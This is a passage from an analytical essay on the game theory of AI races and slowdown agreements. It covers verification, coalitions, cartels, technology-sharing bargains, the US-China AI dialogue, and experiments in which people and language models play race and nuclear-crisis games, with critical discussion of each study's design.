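The closest match among Scher's methods is a full-time auditor inside each leading developer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A resident auditor at an AI company could follow its research plans, notice unannounced training runs and ask why a model had suddenly improved. This would shorten the detection lag that Fudenberg and Koh model.

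Scher's auditors would work for an authority that the treaty's members set up, whereas the companies admit evaluators voluntarily. An evaluator's work at OpenAI gives Washington no information about DeepSeek, and neither the auditors nor the evaluators would see a secret project at another site.

### How much detection is enough

A treaty can deter cheating even if it would miss most violations. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. Each gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it secretly advances without an answer, and 1 if both race. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it resumes its own development, and both get 1. With a probability *P* of timely discovery, cheating does not pay when

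3.2(1 − *P*) + *P* ≤ 2.5,

which means that *P* must be at least 0.7/2.2, or 32 per cent. But if a government cheated anyway, perhaps because it valued winning more than the model assumes, it would still succeed 68 per cent of the time.

Discovering a secret project is useful only if there is still time to respond. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it started secret work at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after one year, and 5.7 months if it started after two. The time shrinks because computing power keeps growing during the pause. To keep the chance of timely discovery at 32 per cent, the countries must pay for more and more monitoring, until it costs more than they gain from cooperating.

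| Case | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Restarting development takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| The country behind matches the leader's safety research | Month 25.5 |
| The country behind has as much computing power as the leader | It cannot start |

Freezing computing power, which Forethought favours for other reasons, would stop this clock.

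The dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence. The model also treats cheating as successful once the country behind overtakes the paused leader. But in the main example, the leader would still finish first if it restarted on schedule after 36 months, so the country behind would gain nothing by cheating if finishing first were all that mattered.

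Greater danger can also make the agreement harder to enforce. When Gan uses the scenario's own risks, a race from the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, so the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a violation by racing. As a result, no amount of monitoring deters cheating in the first six months. The threat to race becomes believable only after safety research has made a race less dangerous. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

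### Secrets and targets

Gan counts the resources that monitoring requires, but inspection may also give a rival useful information. An inspector could learn a valuable algorithm, and a list of data centres would help a rival that was planning sabotage. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to reassure a rival can threaten a country's security.

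By Gan's numbers, each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, and the monitoring needed at the start reduces that gain by 0.86. If admitting inspectors also exposed secrets worth more than the remaining 0.64 to either country, that country would refuse the agreement, even if the inspectors were certain to do their job well.

One way to protect a developer's secrets is to tell inspectors only whether it has broken a rule. Scher suggests that an AI system could read a company's code and report only violations. But inspectors would need to know that the system had read all the code and that nobody had tampered with the system. *Proof-of-training* methods, which Koopmanschap and Barten survey, are meant to let an inspector check what a developer has trained without revealing its secrets.

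Both governments would have to trust such tools, so it would help to develop them together. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. Inspectors could then check the project without seeing much else. This expectation is plausible for a government project with its own buildings and staff, but it fits today's leading developers poorly because the same companies build frontier models and sell AI services to millions of customers.

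The danger of sabotage is harder to remove. Declaring the largest data centres reveals little, since they are already visible in satellite images. But Koopmanschap and Barten's plan gathers a country's chips into monitored sites where an operator can cut off the power from a single point. This arrangement also makes the chips easier to attack, and it is the opposite of the dispersal that Mazarr recommends. A government that feared a surprise attack would have good reason to leave some of its chips undeclared.

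## Coalitions: agreements among more than two players

Two governments could verify a treaty perfectly and still fail to slow AI development if a third country continued it. Much of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* concerns games with three or more players, where each player must decide whom to join as well as how to play. Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked which groups would form and how their members would divide the gain.

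### What a group is worth

Von Neumann and Morgenstern described such a game by its *characteristic function*, which assigns a number v(S) to every coalition, or group of players, S. This number is the most that the coalition can guarantee itself when its members act together and everyone else combines against them. Since the game then has only two sides, the minimax theorem gives v(S).

The members then divide the total through *side payments*, which are transfers between players outside the rules of the game. The theory therefore needs a payoff that one player can hand to another, such as money.

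Suppose a government will award a contract worth 1 to any two of three companies that bid together. A company alone gets nothing, any pair can secure 1, and all three together also get 1. This is the three-player majority game:

v(A) = v(B) = v(C) = 0

v(AB) = v(AC) = v(BC) = v(ABC) = 1.

A and B might join and take 1/2 each, leaving C with nothing. C can then offer A 0.6 and keep 0.4, which is better for both A and C. B can respond by offering C an even split. Whichever pair forms, the company left out can always offer one of its members a larger share.

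No division escapes this. Let the three shares be a, b and c. A pair has no reason to break away only if its members already get at least 1 between them, so a safe division needs

a + b ≥ 1, a + c ≥ 1 and b + c ≥ 1.

Adding these inequalities gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 3, so the shares would have to total at least 1.5, but there is only 1 to divide. Even an equal split fails, because any two companies would hold 2/3 between them and could take 1 by acting together.

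Von Neumann and Morgenstern therefore looked for a set of divisions instead of a single one. A division X *dominates* a division Y if some coalition can secure what X gives its members and each member gets more in X than in Y. A set of divisions is a *stable set* if no division in it dominates another and every division outside it is dominated by at least one inside it.

In the majority game, the three even splits (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2) form a stable set. Moving from one to another benefits only one company, but two must agree to the move. Any other division gives at least two companies less than 1/2, and those two would both gain by splitting evenly with each other. A therefore has a reason to distrust C's offer of 0.6. If A accepts, B has 0 and C has 0.4, so B and C could both gain by switching to an even split that leaves A with nothing.

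Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared a stable set to an accepted standard of behaviour in a society. The majority game has infinitely many stable sets. In some, two companies leave the third a fixed amount below 1/2 and may divide the rest in any way. The theory doesn't determine which standard the players will adopt or who will be left out.

### Why it matters who enforces the agreement

Von Neumann's theory assumes that agreements are binding. In the majority game, C must therefore make its offer before A and B sign a contract. Without a binding contract, C can tempt A away at any time, even after B has spent heavily on the joint bid. Nash's theory assumes that agreements are not binding, so an agreement lasts only if it is an equilibrium.

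Companies can usually ask a court to enforce a contract, but courts generally refuse to enforce one that breaks competition law. Without an exemption, AI companies that agreed to slow down might be no better protected against a defector than states, which have no such court. Coalition theory can still show who would gain from joining an agreement and who could tempt a member away, though it can't show that states will keep their promises.

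### Who would stay outside a slowdown

A slowdown differs from the majority game because developers left out of the agreement may benefit from it. In an invented example with five developers, each one that slows down loses 5 but reduces the expected damage to every developer, including itself, by 2.

| Developers in the pact | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
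| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | None left outside |

All five players would do well in a pact of five, but each would do better by leaving while the other four kept to it. A pact of four has the same problem, since a member that leaves raises its payoff from 3 to 6. Only a pact of three holds together without enforcement. If one member left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would stop and the leaver would get 0.

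A promise to slow down only if everyone does, like the one Anthropic made in June, could in principle keep all five companies in the agreement, because a company that refused would get 0 instead of 5. But the promise is hard to believe, because if one company refused, the other four could still get 3 each by slowing down anyway.

Developers outside the agreement would also gain on its members. Chinese companies could keep training models while American ones waited. So could makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which nobody can recall after release. With more teams in the race, the leaders would have to watch more possible defectors.

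Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts AI development with the outcome of the 1975 Asilomar conference, which helped keep research on new DNA technologies from getting ahead of safety. The article argues that commercial rivals rarely show such restraint, though scientific rivals may. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

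But the characteristic function can exaggerate the threat from outsiders, because it measures what a coalition can secure if everyone else tries to hurt it. A Chinese developer outside an American pact would race for its own profit, and it has its own reasons to avoid a catastrophe. A coalition that plans for the developer's most hostile behaviour makes the same mistake as the maximin player in a stag hunt, who gives up the gains from cooperation to guard against the worst case.

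### The cartel objection

Some opponents see a slowdown pact as a cartel, an agreement among sellers to restrict competition. World Journal's *AI的囚徒困境 惟賴默契與互信* reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of technology advisers, accused the leading AI companies of pretending that competition law had to be suspended so that they could form a cartel. Nvidia and Meta also opposed a slowdown, which the newspaper attributes to self-interest, since Nvidia sells the chips and Meta is not among the top three developers. China called the proposal a delaying tactic by American AI giants.

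Incumbents could gain from such a pact. If its rules also bound smaller companies, today's leaders would keep their positions without spending as much on research. Amodei's plan also included strict limits on chip exports, which would hold back Chinese rivals no matter how careful they were.

In reply, World Journal argues that the attack on Hugging Face showed Anthropic and OpenAI how quickly AI was improving itself, and that misuse will be hard to contain unless developers impose controls at the research stage. This is a reason to set limits, but it doesn't justify letting the leading companies write them.

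The fall in AI shares after Amodei's first essay is only weak evidence against the objection. Investors who expected a profitable cartel should have been buying, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was listed at the time, so the fall mainly reflected what investors expected for other companies, such as suppliers that would sell fewer chips.

Whether a pact works as a cartel depends largely on what it restricts. Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader. A cap on capability at the leader's present level lets the follower catch up in six months, so a cartel would have little reason to want one. A freeze on everyone's research preserves the leader's advantage for as long as the freeze lasts. Expensive compulsory audits would also favour incumbents, because a large company can spread the cost over more customers. The cartel objection would be much weaker if a public authority set the limits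 and admitted new companies on equal terms.

### Paying a laggard with discoveries

Leaders could instead offer others benefits for not racing. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a bargain in which the leading state shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stops its own research. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs.

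In the model, two states each decide in every period whether to do research. Research may produce a discovery, and any discovery may be the breakthrough that ends the race. Research also causes accidents that hurt both states. Under the bargain, the leader hands over one older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so its lead stays the same size, but it keeps the final breakthrough. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

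The leader is then sure to come first. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research. There are fewer accidents because only one state experiments, and it shares designs it has already tested.

Agreement depends on the gap between the two. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the breakthrough gives the winner a payoff of 1 per period and the loser a payoff of −4.

| Leader's advantage | Leader | Laggard | Result |
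|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Would share | Would rather race | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Would share | Would hold back | Bargain |
| 3 or more | Would rather not share | Would hold back | Race |

A laggard that is only one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give it up. A leader that is far ahead has too little to fear. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 a period in this example. The leader gets all of that while it alone has the discovery, and half once both states do. Withholding one discovery therefore brings it an extra 0.45 in every later period. A payoff one period later counts for 95 per cent as much, so the total is

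0.45 × 0.95/(1 − 0.95) = 8.55.

If the laggard has almost no chance of winning, the leader loses less than this in the race that follows. The laggard races anyway because ordinary discoveries are valuable enough to justify its research even if it never wins.

Raising the stakes can make the bargain easier to reach. If the penalty for losing is only 1 a period instead of 4, the leader is unwilling to share at any gap. With more to lose, it will pay to keep even a fairly distant rival out of the race. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, the leader may not need to pay, because a laggard that is far enough behind gives up anyway. If they are worth too much, the two can't reach a bargain at any gap.

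Paying a laggard to stop racing often works less well than sharing technology with it. Unless some authority enforces the contract, a laggard can take one large payment and keep racing. With regular payments, the laggard falls further behind while it does no research, so the leader has less and less reason to pay. If the laggard can foresee when the payments will stop, it will start racing before then, and the leader, expecting this, will stop paying sooner. The same reasoning can apply to each earlier payment, until the leader makes none at all. Sharing discoveries avoids this by keeping the laggard close enough to threaten a return to the race. But Stafford and Trager also find cases in which only money works.

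The bargain can sometimes survive without verification. If the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, the laggard may still comply when the breakthrough is probably far off, or when accidents are likely or damaging, because secret research costs money and an accident would expose it. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can hand one over on fixed dates. This works when the likelihood and value of discoveries fall within some middle range, provided that any one discovery is unlikely to be the breakthrough. Bad luck can still end the deal, because the laggard cannot tell whether the leader has run out of discoveries to share or is cheating.

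In each of these results, only one state is unable to monitor the other, so they do not show that a bargain would survive if neither could. They also give little reason to expect a bargain to hold if both governments think the breakthrough is close.

Stafford and Trager compare the bargain to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Other countries, several of them able to build a bomb within a decade, objected to giving up weapons that the superpowers kept. From 1967, the drafters added commitments to share civilian nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the text in June 1968. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so.

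Alliances and security guarantees also help to explain that number. Some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek a bomb, though one of them also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. The comparison with AI is also weaker because inspectors can tell a power station from a bomb factory, while a method for training a useful AI model may also help to train a dangerous one.

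### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to exchange information, though not in return for restraint. According to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed a channel for AI concerns while in New York on 20 September 2026. A few days later, Trump and Xi approved the channel and the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the China-US AI Dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The next exchange was due in November.

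The two sides still had to settle what the channel was for. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese state media account Yuyuan Tantian said the governments needed to agree in November on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what should happen if one of them failed to report. The account also wanted more countries to have a say.

An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom The Straits Times quotes, asks how either government would convince the other that it was not attacking if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure by accident. Suppose Washington finds Chinese agents in its power grid and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing sent them deliberately. If Beijing would call to deny it either way, the call tells Washington nothing. If a guilty government would call only half the time, perhaps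 because callers must hand over records and help to shut the agents down, the chance of a deliberate attack after a call falls to

0.3 × 0.5/(0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) = 0.18.

So the channel will be more useful if a call has to come with evidence. Even then, it would not slow the race, because it would not change the rewards for coming first.

At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, the leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with their spoken understanding that humans should take part in military decisions. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue, but it is unclear whether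 the dialogue went ahead.

Stafford and Trager's bargain would cover the testing methods Bessent expected the two sides to share, but neither country has offered in the dialogue to give up any research in return. On chips, Washington has moved away from a bargain. In the week of the summit, it placed new restrictions on remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Beijing objected. Chips may also be losing their value as an inducement. According to TechRadar, Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia H200 processors they could still buy, because China was building its own supply.

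Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The dialogue can still be useful without producing a treaty, since neither side wants an accident to start a war.

### Countries that can join either side

Other countries are joining coalitions around the two powers. The Standard's editorial *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* describes Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure AI supply chains and has grown to 26 signatories since December 2025. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which now has 37 members, mostly from the Global South.

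Some players have more bargaining power than they would in the majority game. Suppose A can secure 1 with either B or C, but B and C together get nothing. The only division safe from every coalition gives A everything, because B and C can each undercut the other. A country with the only supplier of an essential machine is in A's position. If A and B are both essential, any split between the two is safe, and the theory doesn't determine which one their bargaining will produce. The United States and its partners control much of the chip supply, while China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, so each side can hurt the other by withholding supplies.

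Countries that both sides need may also try to deal with both. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. Australia and Singapore signed a Pax Silica declaration on 15 November. Within days, Australia had agreed to an AI dialogue with Beijing, and Singapore was discussing AI cooperation in health care and manufacturing. Neither country broke a promise, because the declaration is not binding.

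## How people and language models play these games

People may not play the equilibrium of a small game, even though anyone can work it out. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND, tested this in January 1950 with the game later called the prisoner's dilemma. The economist Armen Alchian and John Williams, who headed RAND's mathematics division, played it 100 times in a row without talking to each other. The payoffs were in cents, with Alchian's listed first.

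| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Alchian defects** | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

Defecting is the dominant strategy for both Alchian and Williams. Because they knew that round 100 was the last, the theory predicts that they would defect in every round, leaving Alchian with nothing and Williams with 50 cents. Instead, Alchian cooperated in 68 rounds and Williams in 78. Both cooperated in 60 rounds, and both defected in only 14. Alchian earned 40 cents and Williams 65. If they had always cooperated, Alchian would have earned 50 cents and Williams a dollar.

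In Flood's report, *Some Experimental Games* (1952), Nash objected that the experiment did not test his equilibrium, because Alchian and Williams had played one long game of 100 moves, not 100 separate games. He accepted that constant defection was still the only exact equilibrium of the long game. But he pointed out that if both players used what is now called a grim trigger, they would be very close to an equilibrium, since defecting only in the last round would gain Alchian half a cent and Williams one cent. If they did not know when the game would end, the grim trigger could be an exact equilibrium. This makes the result less damaging to the theory than it first looked, though one pair playing for pennies is very little evidence either way.

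### RAND's two Cold War games

In the mid-1950s, RAND's mathematicians and its social scientists each built a game about the Cold War. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, published in *Texas National Security Review*, compares the two games using RAND's archives. The mathematicians greatly simplified the world to express it in payoff tables. The social scientists wanted to include history, culture and psychology, and let their players act more freely.

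The mathematicians' game escalated to nuclear war several times, but the social scientists' game never did. In one session of the mathematicians' game, the American and Soviet players began with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, representing an invented Middle Eastern power, then occupied both countries. W. P. Davison later wrote that participants in the social scientists' game felt a "crushing responsibility" and sometimes found it exhausting. People who had called for bold policies in their lectures and publications usually became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised.

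*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the difference to the emotion that the more realistic game aroused. It argues that self-interest or the logic of deterrence would have produced restraint in both games. But that follows only if restraint was equally advantageous in both. If the mathematicians' tables rewarded an early strike, their players may have been reasoning correctly about a badly designed game. The two divisions also used different rules, and nobody assigned players to the games at random. The comparison therefore shows that nuclear use can differ greatly between games of different design, but not that realism caused the difference.

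### People in an AI race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han report a more controlled test in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished. Participants played in pairs and were told that they each represented a company in a technological race.

In every round, each player chose between a safe move, which advanced one step, and an unsafe move, which advanced one and a half steps and also paid more. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the points. The winner, but not the loser, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything he had earned in the race. Domingos and Han set the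 probability of this setback in proportion to the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The next table gives the expected points if each player picks one kind of move and keeps to it. Its last column shows how often people actually chose the unsafe move after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe alone | Both safe | Both unsafe | Safe alone | Game | Unsafe moves by people |
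|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 59 | 61 | 5 | Deadlock | 64% |
| 60% | 49 | 59 | 27 | 5 | Stag hunt | 56% |
| 90% | 12 | 59 | 7 | 5 | Stag hunt | 56% |

By the earlier formula for stag hunts, a player in the 60 per cent group should stay safe only if he is more than 68 per cent sure that his rival will too, while a player in the 90 per cent group needs to be only about 3 per cent sure. People should therefore have played safe much more often in the 90 per cent group. Domingos and Han registered a prediction of this kind before collecting their data, but they found no difference between the groups.

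The 10 per cent group did take more risks, although one caption in the paper reverses this. That comparison is weaker, because Domingos and Han added the group after seeing how the others behaved. About 69 per cent of its players came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. When Domingos and Han adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between risk levels were no longer statistically significant.

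Players could also mix safe and unsafe moves, which helps to explain why so many took risks even in the 90 per cent group. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe move wins the prize and carries only a 10 per cent risk of a setback. Playing it earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying safe. But a rival who sees the move can respond with an unsafe move, and the race can then become dangerous for both.

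The odds that a human player would make an unsafe move were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. Players' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices in the race, contrary to another of Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions. The paper's title claims that falling behind drives unsafe development, but this has less support. Players who were behind took more risks if both sides had just played safe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. It did not hold after a player's own unsafe move. Domingos and Han chose the analyses behind the findings on rivals' moves and race position after their original predictions had failed, so these findings need a fresh test.

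The experiment also leaves out the shared danger that most models of the AI race depend on. In the experiment, a setback hurts only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill people in both countries. This omission could bias the result either way, because people might be more careful if they could also harm others, or less careful if they bore only part of the harm themselves.

### Language models in the same race

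Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. Each played 30 races against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, unsafe moves made up 17 per cent of GPT-5-nano's moves, 22 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5's and 33 per cent of Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, was close to the human figure of 56 per cent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

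The models also differed in how they responded to risk. When the maximum risk rose from 10 to 60 and then 90 per cent, Gemini 3 Flash cut its unsafe moves from 100 per cent to 72 and then 54, while GPT-5-nano stayed between 12 and 15 per cent. Claude Opus 5 was almost always unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, which is closer to the table above than people's choices were. But a model playing a copy of itself has an advantage over two strangers, because the copies tend to make the same choice and so are mostly choosing between "both safe" and "both unsafe".

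Players with similar averages can behave differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into 11 common patterns and found all 11 among people, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. The rival's last move was the best predictor of the next move for both people and Claude Sonnet 5, but it was almost useless for predicting GPT-5-nano's. A researcher who substituted GPT-5.4-nano for people because its average was similar would misjudge how people respond to each other.

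Instructions had a much larger effect than the risk level usually did. When Pham and colleagues told models that they represented a very cautious or a very risk-loving executive, the share of unsafe moves changed by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is therefore doubtful that these models have a stable attitude to risk that such a game could measure.

The seven models may not have followed the game. Pham and his co-authors tested this ability in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and got expected payoffs right 17 per cent of the time. Larger models may do much better, but the seven were not tested this way.

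The study also included races with three, four and five players, using only the two small OpenAI models.

| | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 16% unsafe | 27% unsafe | 22% unsafe |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 84% unsafe | 87% unsafe | 84% unsafe |

Armstrong and his co-authors' model predicts that more teams usually make a race more dangerous. These results neither support nor contradict this prediction, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, and there were only ten races for each combination of language model, risk level and group size.

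### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced their intentions and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. The program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew this was an accident.

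The models escalated readily. None ever chose any of the eight actions that gave ground, even when losing. After one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be just a threat, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

Payne writes that tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets rather than cities, were used in 95 per cent of games. This overstates what he measured, because the figure includes every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards, and two of those higher actions are only threats. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that the accident rule turned into all-out war.

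GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. The theory of repeated games may explain this, since restraint tends to break down when players know which turn is the last. But the scenarios also differed in other ways. In one of those with a deadline, defeat meant the end of the government and the imprisonment or execution of its leaders. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenario.

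His rules also favoured escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and territory usually decided the winner. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but the rules had no separate penalty for deaths. Gemini deliberately chose nuclear war in a scenario where both players read that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that success required decisive nuclear action. This is much closer to the earlier example, where striking is the dominant strategy because the victim cannot retaliate, than to a world with missile submarines. A model that strikes first under such instructions may simply be following them.

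Payne suggests that the models might lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. That would fit what RAND's social scientists reported, that their players held back because the game felt real. But no people played Payne's game, so he cannot show that they would have acted differently. He cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and others in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. He also says 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all his findings.

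### Would governments and companies play the same way?

The designers chose the payoffs in all these games, so an experiment can show how people behave in a stag hunt but not whether the United States and China are in one.

The stakes were also tiny. Someone who risks £2 to make a race more exciting might be very careful with a company worth a trillion dollars. But money is not the only thing that makes players careful. Davison's players found the responsibility exhausting even though they had no real country to lose.

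A volunteer on Prolific decides alone within two minutes, while a government has months and a staff that can calculate expected payoffs, so it might follow the theory more closely. But a government also has rival departments and elections, which the theory usually leaves out. In the race experiment with human players, raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no clear difference to how people played. Even with these differences between volunteers and governments, that result is a reason to doubt that behaviour will change sharply once a danger passes a calculated threshold, as it does in the RAND model of the United States and China.

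The tendency to answer a rival's last move in kind is more likely to carry over to companies. It is an old finding in repeated games, and players can do it without calculating an equilibrium. If companies behave this way, one developer's visible shortcuts or visible restraint could spread through the industry.

The experiments with language models are direct evidence about the advice a government might get if it consulted one. Payne notes that defence ministries are already exploring AI for intelligence analysis and planning. An official who asked a model whether to race could get opposite answers depending on the model and on whether he had described his government as cautious or bold.
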